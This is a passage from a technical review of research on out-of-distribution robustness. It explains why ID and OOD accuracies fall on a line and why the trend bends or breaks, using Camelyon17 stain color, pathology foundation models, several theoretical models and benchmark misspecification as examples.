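C is larger when hospitals differ more from one another and when the label depends more on the useful features that vary between them. If hospitals differed in 50 ways, this minimum would be 94% of C with three training hospitals and 88% with six. Adding patches from the same hospitals doesn't lower it, so for this purpose the 302,436 training patches count as three examples.

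The theorem concerns the average error, so it doesn't directly explain why two seeds give different results. A plausible link is that when the training data allow several solutions, small random differences in training decide which one a network learns. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training on different numbers of hospitals and seeing how the spread changes, though the dataset has only five hospitals, which limits how much they can vary the number. iWildCam, with 243 training cameras, shows a line, which fits the explanation but is weak evidence because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

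### Stain color

Koh and colleagues balanced the classes within each hospital, so a network can't predict the class just by recognizing which hospital a patch comes from, but it can still use color. Gao and colleagues plotted the colors of tumor and normal patches separately for the three training hospitals and found that the two classes' average colors differed enough that a network could partly separate them with a simple threshold. A threshold that works for those hospitals may be badly wrong for one with different stains.

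Gao and colleagues discouraged this shortcut with stain color jitter, a method from earlier pathology research. It represents each training patch in terms of the two dyes and randomly changes their intensities without altering the shapes of the cells. Networks trained this way reached 90.5% accuracy at the test hospital. The other methods they compared, which included general-purpose image changes and methods that try to make a network ignore all differences between hospitals, reached at most 75.3%.

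Gao and colleagues argue that ignoring all differences between hospitals goes too far, because some are useful, such as the signs of cancer stage. In their linear model, a method that randomizes every feature that varies between hospitals has a constant excess error, C, however many hospitals it trains on. Randomizing only the useless features leaves less to learn from each hospital, so a few hospitals can be enough.

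Effective robustness couldn't be calculated on Camelyon17 because there is no usable baseline trend. However, the networks trained with stain jitter did much better at the test hospital than other networks with similar ID accuracy. Stain jitter added only 1.1 points when used to fine-tune a large CLIP model, which already scored 96.0% at that hospital without it.

Correcting the color directly works even better than varying it, at least for the spread between seeds. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* used Macenko normalization, which estimates the colors of the two dyes in each image and redraws the image with the dye colors of a single reference patch. The reference came from the training set, and the method used no statistics from the held-out hospital. The results there were:

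| Color treatment | AUC at the held-out hospital | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.059 |
| Macenko normalization | 0.984 | 0.001 |
| Standardizing each color channel in each image | 0.987 | 0.002 |
| A fixed random change of color | 0.631 | 0.074 |

The random change serves as a control, and it shows that altering the colors is not enough by itself. The method has to bring images from different hospitals closer together. Before normalization, the average color at the held-out hospital was 3.0 standard deviations from the training data's average, and afterward it was 0.4 standard deviations from it.

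This is the strongest evidence that color causes most of the problem. The networks still trained on the same small set of slides from three hospitals, yet both the drop and the differences between seeds almost vanished. It also suggests that three hospitals are enough once color is accounted for, as the theory of Gao and colleagues would predict. But AUC measures only how well a network ranks patches, so a network with an AUC of 0.984 could still have lower accuracy than its AUC suggests if its cutoff suits the training hospitals better than the new one.

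Other results leave room for smaller causes. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, single networks trained with varied stain colors still showed large swings in OOD accuracy. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) describes an older method that uses a neural network to repaint patches in different staining styles. The paper measured how much tumor detection, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, varied between unseen Camelyon17 hospitals. The standard deviation between hospitals was 0.22 with geometric changes alone, 0.14 with ordinary color changes and 0.08 with the repainted patches, so the differences shrank a lot but didn't disappear.

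### One new hospital is a poor guide to another

On Camelyon17, data from a fourth hospital doesn't reliably help a developer find the networks that will do well at a fifth. Stopping each run at its best accuracy at the validation hospital raised the R² of the fit with the test hospital only from 0.39 to 0.46 (see the R² table).

The three training methods that Koh and colleagues compared with ordinary training all did slightly better than it at the validation hospital and worse at the test hospital. CORAL, for example, scored 86.2% at the validation hospital, compared with 84.9% for ordinary training, but 59.5% at the test hospital, compared with 70.3%. With ten runs each, most of these differences could be due to chance, but CORAL's deficit of almost 11 points at the test hospital is unlikely to be.

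The line breaks partly because WILDS deliberately chose a test hospital whose slides look unusual. A network can classify the validation hospital's slides accurately and still fail on the test hospital's because their colors differ. With a different test hospital, the drop in accuracy might well have been smaller and the trend clearer.

### Can higher ID accuracy mean lower OOD accuracy?

If a network keeps improving on the training slides by relying more on their colors, its ID accuracy could rise while its OOD accuracy falls. Teney and colleagues found this pattern on Camelyon17.

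They started from ten DenseNet networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds. They froze each network except for its last layer, a linear classifier that turns internal features into a prediction. Then they retrained that layer from scratch ten times, each with a new seed, and saved the model after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

Such models tend to be very similar, so the researchers also trained groups of 24 classifiers that had to differ from one another. They gave each group two goals:

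1. Each classifier should label the training patches correctly.
2. The classifiers should depend on different features. For every pair, the method compares how each classifier's prediction would change if the features changed slightly, and it penalizes pairs that respond in the same way.

The second goal gave some classifiers a reason to use features that ordinary training neglects. In total, this produced 24,000 more models.

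ID accuracy varied very little among the ordinary models from any one network, but for nearly all ten networks, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. This pattern was much easier to see with the more varied classifiers. For some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak, then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

Other researchers could easily miss this pattern. Suppose extra training takes a network from 95% ID and 80% OOD accuracy to 96% and 74%. A developer who keeps the version with the best ID accuracy keeps the second one. If everyone does the same, the plot contains only models trained past the point where OOD accuracy starts to fall, all with similar ID accuracy. Pooling different networks hides the pattern further, because their typical levels of OOD accuracy differ by more than the decline within any one network. When Teney and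 colleagues kept only the ordinary models from their own data that were trained for all ten passes, and put the ten networks on one plot, they got the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Teney and colleagues tested five datasets besides Camelyon17 and found an inverse pattern, to different extents, on four. One was the WILDS dataset of online comments, where a small language model detects toxic comments and the OOD score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The pattern was clear when they fine-tuned the whole model and minimal when they trained only its last layer.

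*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) supports the general claim, although it is not a direct reply. It shows that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the two accuracies move in opposite directions.

The Camelyon17 experiment doesn't show how often a developer would meet the trade-off in practice, because the researchers retrained only the last layer and designed the second group of classifiers to be unusual. The decline among ordinary models is real but happens within a very narrow range of ID accuracy. The trade-off also isn't a fixed property of the task. Teney and colleagues point out that methods that use knowledge about the slides had already beaten both their best ID accuracy and their best OOD accuracy, so a developer who knows that stain color is unreliable doesn't have to give up ID accuracy to do well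 at a new hospital.

Still, their advice to track more than one score is sensible on this dataset. R² rose to 0.77 when Miller and colleagues used ID accuracy to decide when to stop training, possibly because this rule gives every model a comparable stopping point and so removes some of the variation that builds up during training. The better fit doesn't show that the models chosen this way are the best ones for a new hospital.

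### Do models pretrained on pathology slides avoid the problem?

ImageNet contains very few tissue slides, so it isn't surprising that pretraining on it didn't restore the line. Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on slides, usually without labels. Most of those compared in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) were pretrained on between 6,000 and 1.5 million slides. One might expect a model trained on so many slides to ignore stain color.

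So far, most of them don't. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive. The patches covered five types of cancer and came from five medical centers. For each patch, the researchers found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, and calculated a robustness index:

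robustness index = neighbors with the same cancer type ÷ neighbors from the same center

An index above 1 means similarity depends more on cancer type than on the center. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Newer versions did not always score higher. UNI2-h scored 0.93, up from 0.88 for UNI, but Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, down from 0.84 for Phikon.

A simple classifier could also identify the center from the models' features. With Phikon-v2, it identified the right center 99.3% of the time and the right cancer type only 83.0% of the time. De Jong and colleagues found that this information about the center caused errors. They looked at breast and colon cancer patches that a nearest-neighbor classifier had confused, and checked which centers the misleading neighbors came from. Under Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbors came from the same center as the misclassified patch,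 compared with the roughly 20% expected if the center had no influence.

These patches are not from Camelyon17. Nearest-neighbor classifiers are also especially sensitive to this problem because they use every feature the model provides. A classifier trained on several hospitals could learn to give less weight to the features that reveal which hospital a patch came from.

PathoROB, a later benchmark built around a version of the same index, does include Camelyon slides. It covers 28 tissue and disease classes from 34 medical centers, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with none fully robust. These scores are not comparable with the 1.2 for Virchow2 because PathoROB calculates its index differently. Models pretrained on more data tended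 to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Some of the drop in performance remained even after the researchers normalized the stains and corrected the models' features for differences between centers. The recovery was less complete than the small ResNet's after stain normalization on Camelyon17, perhaps because PathoROB has many more centers and classes, which can differ in more than color.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used further training to raise the PathoROB index of every model it tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. The models ended up close to 0.9, and the largest gains were on the Camelyon slides. The features separated the biological classes almost as well as before. Developers therefore seem able to remove most of the information about the center, but pretraining on many slides is not a dependable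 way to do it.

*PRISM* tested transfer between hospitals on Camelyon17. It trained classifiers on the features of eight pathology models, using patches from one hospital at a time, and tested them at each of the other four. How well a classifier's confidence matched its accuracy depended mostly on the test hospital. This suggests that even with pathology models, a good result at one new hospital is little guide to how far to trust the same classifier's confidence at another.

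## Why would accuracies fall on a line, and what bends it?

The line has two main explanations. One is that a shift often changes the data in ways unrelated to what the models have learned, so it weakens all of them by about the same factor. The other is that models tend to get the same examples right, so a shift moves their accuracies together. The trend can bend or even reverse when models rely on features that the shift changes. Researchers have developed these ideas in simplified mathematical settings and tested them mostly on datasets outside WILDS.

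### A shift in a random direction

Miller and colleagues start with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. It has two equally common classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers (its features). Examples of the first class are normally distributed around a point μ and examples of the second around −μ, both with standard deviation σ in every direction.

In the new setting, the classes have a different center and a different amount of noise:

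μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

If α is below 1, the classes move closer together, and if γ is above 1, they become noisier. The term βΔ moves the class centers a distance β in a random direction Δ, which is a vector of length 1. (Here β is just a number, not the baseline trend from earlier.)

A linear classifier has one weight per feature. It computes a score θ·x, where θ is the list of weights, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Its two accuracies follow in three steps:

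1. Multiply the score by the label y, so that a positive result means a correct prediction. In the original setting, this number has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
2. A normally distributed number is positive with probability Φ(mean ÷ standard deviation). So Φ⁻¹(ID) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ).
3. For the new setting, replace μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ. This gives

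Φ⁻¹(OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line on the probit scale, with the same slope α/γ for every classifier. The second term is how far a classifier lies from that line. It depends on θ·Δ/‖θ‖, the overlap between the classifier's direction and the direction of the shift, which ranges from −1 to 1.

With many features, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and their overlap is typically about 1/√d. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

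(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The simulation used d = 100,000, σ ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. These values give a slope of 0.7, so the line predicts 81.5% OOD accuracy for a classifier with 90% ID accuracy. The typical deviation from the line is 0.05 probit units, or about 1.3 percentage points at that level. By the formula, a single classifier is within 0.14 units of the line with 95% probability, and 1,000 classifiers are all within 0.23 units with the same probability.

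How closely the accuracies follow a line depends heavily on the number of features. With 1,000 features and the other values unchanged, the typical deviation would be 0.5 units. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy could then easily score anywhere from 65% to 92% in the new setting, so the points would look more scattered than linear.

The proof covers only linear classifiers that don't depend on Δ, which includes any trained only on data from the original setting. In the simulation, nearest neighbors and random forests fell on the same line, although neither is linear. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that something similar happens with neural networks. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) derives a linear relationship in another simple setting, where a model predicts a number from randomly generated features, so the result isn't limited to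 two-class problems.

### When the shift is related to the classifier

The argument depends on Δ being random relative to the classifier. To show what happens otherwise, Miller and colleagues picked one of their simulated classifiers and moved the class centers directly against it, with Δ only 0.03 long instead of 1. This still lowers that classifier's OOD accuracy by 0.47 probit units, more than nine times the typical effect of a full-length random shift. If its ID accuracy were 90%, its OOD accuracy would be about 66% instead of 81.5%. Classifiers that point in a different direction would hardly move, so the accuracies would no longer fall on a single line.

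Such a shift can arise without anyone designing it. If a group of models all learn to use color and the new setting mostly changes color, the shift is aligned with the models.

The overlap can also help a classifier. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a third setting that resembled the new one. The resulting classifiers had higher OOD accuracy and lower ID accuracy than those trained without the extra examples, and the classifiers trained with each amount fell roughly on their own line. Pretraining could raise a model above the baseline in the same way, since the pretraining data may contain information about the shift.

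### When the noise changes shape

The derivation also assumes equal noise in every direction. If some features are much noisier than others and the shift adds the same amount of noise to all of them, classifiers that rely on the noisy features lose little accuracy, but those that rely on the less noisy features can lose a lot.

In the simulation of this case, 490 features had a variance of 0.5 and ten had a variance of 0.005. The shift added 0.125 to each. Take two classifiers with 90% ID accuracy, one using only the noisy features and the other only the quiet ones:

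| Features used | Variance before | Variance after | Probit accuracy multiplied by | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.89 | 87.4% |
| Quiet | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 59.9% |

The two classifiers have the same ID accuracy, but their accuracies differ by more than 27 points in the new setting. If the shift had multiplied all the variances by the same factor, both would have lost the same share of their probit accuracy and stayed on the same line.

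The model predicts a line when the shift preserves the shape of the noise and a looser relationship when it doesn't. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adding independent noise to every pixel gave an R² of 0.44, while adding noise with the same pattern of variances and correlations as the photographs gave 0.93.

This is good evidence for the noise part of the theory, since the researchers changed one property and got the predicted result, but it is only one experiment with artificial noise. They also found that many kinds of synthetic image corruption give straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they could not explain why.

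### Models that get the same images right

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer an explanation based on how similar the models are to one another. It doesn't require linear classifiers or normally distributed data.

If three models have 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy, and each correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does, then all three are right on 60% of the images, the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. These shares change in a new setting. If the two 10% shares grow or shrink by the same factor, the models' accuracies stay equally spaced and the points stay on a line.

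The ordering alone isn't enough. If the three shares became 50%, 40% and 0%, the models would score 50%, 90% and 90%, which is nowhere near a line. Mania and Sra therefore make two assumptions:

- **Similar models.** For any two models, it is rare for the weaker one to be right where the stronger one is wrong. They call the probability of this event the dominance probability.
- **A limited shift.** Take any three models and any pattern of right and wrong answers among them, such as "first and third right, second wrong". If the pattern has probability p in the original data, its probability q in the new data must satisfy

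(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

The second assumption leaves out the patterns where all three models are right or all three are wrong, because changes in those move all three accuracies by the same amount.

Mania and Sra checked both assumptions on 66 ImageNet models. The dominance probability was below 9% for every pair of models and below 5% for 76% of pairs. From the original test set to ImageNetV2, the probability of each pattern fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, plus or minus less than one percentage point.

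With a shift of that size and perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Allowing a dominance probability of 5% raises the limit to 8.4 points. If the models made their mistakes independently, a shift of the same size could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, making the middle model the worst.

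These limits are loose. The ImageNet models stayed within about one point of the fitted line on the probit scale. The theory therefore explains why accuracies fall roughly on a line, but not why they fall so close to it.

It also gives less reason to prefer the probit scale than the Gaussian model does. A straight line fitted to the raw accuracies had an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.998 on the probit scale, but a fit with two straight segments on the raw accuracies reached 0.997. Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit may be a coincidence.

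The assumptions held less well on CIFAR-10. Across 30 models, the upper limit had to allow some patterns to become 170% more likely in a new test set, mostly patterns that were rare to begin with. A limit that high gives a poor guarantee, yet the models still followed a line, so the conditions can't be necessary, at least in this form. Mania and Sra also leave open why models are so similar, which could be because of their shared training data, their designs or something else.

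If similarity keeps models on the line, an effectively robust model might be one that gets different images right than other models do. Mania and Sra guessed that this was true of CLIP. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) measured dominance probabilities on ImageNet and found that zero-shot CLIP and a version of BiT-L, another large pretrained network, had the highest ones, as well as the highest effective robustness. But a version of CLIP adapted to ImageNet had no effective robustness left, and its average dominance probability was still slightly higher than that of a fully trained BiT-L with one point of effective robustness. Getting different images right may therefore make a model more likely to leave the line, but doesn't guarantee it.

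### Curves from changes in subgroup proportions

Some shifts only change how common each subgroup is. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found in *Accuracy on the Curve* that the two accuracies can follow a tight curve instead of a line under these shifts.

Suppose that 90% of the training data come from a majority group and 10% from a minority, while the new setting has equal numbers of both. Then

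ID = 0.9 · majority accuracy + 0.1 · minority accuracy

OOD = 0.5 · majority accuracy + 0.5 · minority accuracy

If minority accuracy rises in a straight line with majority accuracy, OOD accuracy also rises in a straight line with ID accuracy. If the first relationship is curved, so is the second. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Majority | Minority | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 78% | 70% |
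| B | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 82.5% |

Moving from A to B adds eight points of ID accuracy but no OOD accuracy, while moving from B to C adds 6.5 points ID and 12.5 points OOD. A line fitted to models like A and B would greatly underestimate C's OOD accuracy.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of six datasets. In three of them, the class was linked to the subgroup. For example, one contained cat and dog pictures in which 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs were outdoors. These three datasets gave clear curves, even on the probit scale. In part of the range, networks that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. The three datasets without such a link gave gentler curves, which became straight on the probit scale.

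This last result means the findings don't conflict with the lines Miller and colleagues reported. A change in proportions alone can still produce a line on the probit scale. A spurious correlation between the subgroup and the class seems to bend it.

A controlled experiment supports this. The researchers trained networks to tell things that move by air (airplanes and birds) from things that move on land (cars and horses). They always used 10,000 training images, half from each class, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. They varied only how strongly being a vehicle correlated with one of the classes. The stronger the correlation, the more the relationship between the accuracies curved.

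Their theorem is less convincing. For two classes and two subgroups, it gives the difference in accuracy between the subgroups as

gap = [P(class 1) · P(class 0) / (P(majority) · P(minority))] · |π₁ − π₀| · |TPR − TNR|

π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each class that belong to the majority group, so their difference measures the spurious correlation. TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on class 1 and class 0. With equal classes, a 60% majority, shares of 0.9 and 0.3, and class accuracies of 90% and 70%, the gap is 12.5 points. With shares of 0.7 and 0.5, it falls to 4.2 points.

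But the theorem assumes that, within a class, images from the two subgroups look alike. This excludes the most obvious problem, a network learning that an indoor background means "cat". The experiment is better evidence than the formula for the role of spurious correlations.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), which tests methods for predicting OOD performance, provides similar evidence. The methods failed on subgroup shifts with strong spurious correlations. They did not fail this way when the benchmark split PACS, a set of photos and drawings, into subgroups by category, which created no strong spurious correlation.

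### A reversed trend from noisy labels

Sanyal and colleagues explain how higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy. They divide the features into signal features, which determine the correct label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features.

A model that relied only on the signal features would not be affected by the shift. But if some training labels are wrong and the model trains until it fits every label, it has to memorize the mislabeled examples through the nuisance features, because the signal features predict the correct labels. This makes the model sensitive to the shift.

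The main theorem concerns a linear classifier that gives weight to n nuisance features. For any example that it scored as positive before the shift, the probability that the shift turns the score negative is at least

1 − exp(−n · (w_min · g − m/n)² / (2s² · w_max²))

Here w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest sizes of the weights on those features, and m is the highest score of any example. The value g measures how strongly the shift pushes against the weights on average, and s measures how much the shift varies at random. The theorem requires m to be at most n · w_min · g.

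In an invented example, both weights are 1, g = 0.5, s = 1 and m = 5. If the classifier uses 20 nuisance features, the shift turns at least 46% of the positive scores negative, and if it uses 50, at least 98%.

More training data can make this worse. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong, and raised both when the labels were clean.

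The simulation also relied on a very unfavorable shift. Sanyal and colleagues moved each nuisance feature, on average, in whichever direction hurt the trained classifier. As they rotated the shift from this worst direction toward a 90-degree angle, the reversal weakened and the two accuracies became more positively related. In the Gaussian model, a random shift is almost always close to 90 degrees from any classifier. The two theories are therefore compatible. Memorized noise makes a classifier vulnerable, but the trend reverses only if the shift is in a harmful direction.

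A spurious correlation can supply that direction in real images. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on an altered version of FMoW with five classes. They selected training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of regions with types of building or land use, then corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5. The OOD images came from the ordinary WILDS test set. They fine-tuned about 400 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet:

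| Training condition | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Region linked to class, clean labels, all fitted | Rising |
| Region linked to class, noisy labels, all fitted | Falling |
| Region linked to class, noisy labels, not all fitted | Rising, but weaker |
| Region not linked to class, noisy labels | Almost none |

The trend reversed only when the networks both learned a spurious correlation and memorized wrong labels. Stopping training early, using stronger regularization (which discourages large weights) or using a narrower network could each prevent the reversal by keeping the network from fitting every label. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible on satellite images, but corrupting labels half the time is extreme, so the result doesn't mean developers should expect one.

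### What the theories predict for FMoW

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian model can't predict which real shifts will give a line. Like the other theories, though, it does suggest what to look for.

On FMoW, the Gaussian model predicts a line if the changes between the earlier and later images are mostly unrelated to what the networks learned. The observed results do fall on a line, and its slope of 0.952 would mean that α/γ is about 0.95. But the fitted line has an offset of −0.163, and the model predicts none. The difference might arise because the model assumes two classes and FMoW has 62. Miller and colleagues did not estimate α, β and γ from satellite images or compare the shape of the noise in the two periods, so the agreement is only general.

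The similarity theory predicts that, on FMoW, a more accurate network will correctly classify nearly every image that a less accurate one does. Researchers could check this using only saved predictions from the existing networks, but Mania and Sra did not test any WILDS datasets.

Liang and colleagues did not include FMoW in their experiments, but it is also a natural place to look for the curves they describe, because its regions have unequal numbers of images. A strong link between region and class should bend the trend. The closest evidence is that accuracy on the earlier images predicts accuracy in the worst region of the later ones with an R² of at least 0.98, which suggests that any such effect is small.

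Sanyal and colleagues' results imply a rising trend on unaltered FMoW as long as the labels are reasonably clean or the networks don't memorize the label errors. The rising line on that dataset is consistent with their theory, which is the only one of the four that its proposers tested on WILDS images.

### What they predict for iWildCam

In the Gaussian model, pretrained networks can follow a different line on iWildCam if the pretraining data contain information about how new cameras differ. Two separate lines did appear under macro F1. The version of the model with unequal noise also predicts that limiting the size of a classifier's weights helps in the new setting, which resembles the small advantage of the pretrained networks fine-tuned with weight decay. Neither match came from a planned test.

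The Gaussian model and the similarity theory both concern accuracy, the share of examples that a model gets right, so a strict test would have to use accuracy instead of macro F1.

iWildCam contains both ingredients for a reversal, namely wrong labels (from frames that an animal had already left) and distinctive backgrounds at each camera. Sanyal and colleagues' theory suggests that networks which memorize those labels would do worse at new cameras than their ID scores imply. Miller and colleagues removed doubtful frames only from the test data, which says little about memorization during training. A proper test would clean the training labels and see whether the points move closer to a line.

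The theory of changing proportions applies less directly to iWildCam and Camelyon17, because their test images come from cameras and a hospital that are not in the training set.

### What they predict for Camelyon17

Differences in stain color should break the Gaussian result. The networks rely on stain color, so the shift and the classifiers overlap far more than two random directions would. A change confined to a few aspects of color also has the same effect as having few features, so the deviations from the line don't average out.

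The higher R² with varied stain colors fits this account, since a network that gives color less weight overlaps less with the shift. But the researchers weren't testing the theory when they varied the colors, and their direct test of the noise prediction used only CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) includes experiments on Camelyon17, but it studies a related line for how often models disagree with one another.

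The similarity theory can explain the missing line on Camelyon17 only by the size of the shift. Two Camelyon17 networks can both have 95% ID accuracy while one scores 50% at the new hospital and the other 95%. The second can be right where the first is wrong on at most 5% of ID patches, because the first is wrong on only 5% of them. At the new hospital, this must happen on at least 45% of patches, which is at least a ninefold increase. On ImageNetV2, the largest increase was only about 38%, plus less than a percentage point. The theory would therefore lead us to expect no line on Camelyon17, but this is a weak test, because measuring the shift this way requires labels from the new hospital.

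A falling trend on Camelyon17 would fit Sanyal and colleagues' theory if the networks memorized wrong tumor labels and also relied on color. Teney and colleagues found falling trends there but did not vary the label noise. Color alone might produce these trends, and Sanyal and colleagues leave open whether spurious correlations can reverse a trend without noisy labels. Training the same networks on deliberately corrupted labels, with and without stain normalization, would help separate the two causes.

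## Does a straight line show that a dataset is a weak test of robustness?

A straight line is evidence that a dataset is a weak test of whether models avoid spurious correlations, which is one kind of robustness. It doesn't show that the shift is harmless or that no model could do better than the line predicts. The case against datasets with a line comes mainly from two 2025 papers with Olawale Salaudeen as lead author.

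### The argument for distrusting the line

Domain generalization is the study of how to make models work in settings absent from their training data. Many of its methods try to stop a model from using spurious correlations. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared such methods on DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets. They found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, did as well as the best of these methods. Koh and colleagues found a similar result on WILDS.

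In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) suggest that the special methods may work but look useless because the test doesn't require the robustness they are meant to provide. Suppose a model has learned to recognize cows partly by the grass behind them. If most cows in the OOD test also stand on grass, the background still helps, and a method that makes the model ignore it will lower both in-distribution and OOD accuracy.

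They call such a benchmark misspecified. A well-specified benchmark meets this condition:

OOD accuracy using only stable features > OOD accuracy using all features

A feature is stable if its link with the label stays the same in the new setting. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable in this sense only if the spurious correlation reverses in the new setting or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

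An invented example shows how weak is weak enough. A model sees two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The stable one averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, in both settings. The spurious one averages +k and −k in training, and +rk and −rk in the new setting, so r is the share of the link that remains. A classifier that uses only the stable feature scores Φ(1), or 84.1%, in both settings. The classifier with the best ID accuracy uses both features and scores

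ID = Φ(√(1 + k²)) and OOD = Φ((1 + rk²) / √(1 + k²))

It does worse than the stable classifier in the new setting only if

r < 1 / (1 + √(1 + k²))

The right-hand side is always below one half. The spurious link must therefore lose more than half its strength before relying on it costs anything. With k = 1, the ID accuracy of the two-feature classifier is 92.1%, and its OOD accuracy depends on r as follows:

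| Share of the spurious link that remains (r) | OOD accuracy, both features | OOD accuracy, stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 89.8% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (fully reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

On a well-specified benchmark, models that rely heavily on the spurious feature should have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy than models that ignore it. A mix of these models can't fall on a tight rising line, so Salaudeen and colleagues treat a strong positive trend as a sign that a benchmark is misspecified.

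### Which datasets pass?

Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colors, is the standard example of a dataset that passes. Color and label are strongly linked in the training data, and the link reverses in the test data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that standard methods kept high accuracy where the link had its usual direction and did poorly where it was reversed. Adding training data with a reversed link brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one. The difficulty of a test therefore depends on the training data as well as the test data.

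The size of the training set matters too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ordinary models on Colored MNIST with models that saw the digits in gray, so couldn't use color. With 500 training images, the ordinary models scored 69.0% OOD and the gray-image models 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%. This comparison shows how much OOD accuracy the ordinary models lost by using color, without relying on a trend across models.

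Salaudeen and colleagues applied their test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), many of the image datasets failed it because they showed accuracy on the line. The researchers also examined CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of online comments, and concluded that spurious correlations are a concern for text too.

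We can roughly sort the other WILDS datasets using the trends that Miller and colleagues and Baek and colleagues published. FMoW clearly fails the test for being well-specified, and RxRx1 probably does too. iWildCam falls in between. Camelyon17 has no strong positive trend, so it could be well-specified. Networks also do better on it when made to rely less on stain color, which supports this.

### Subsets on which the trend reverses

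A rising trend over a whole test set could still hide a falling trend on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method, OODSelect, works in four steps:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the ID data, with varied architectures, pretraining and settings, and measure their ID accuracy.
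2. Record which models classify each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S and give every OOD example a weight s between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. The researchers repeated this for many sizes and counted a trend as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

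The table gives the largest reversed subset reported for each test set. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| OOD test set | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
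| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 5" | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photos from a new source) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 4" | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (a new camera trap) | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
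| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

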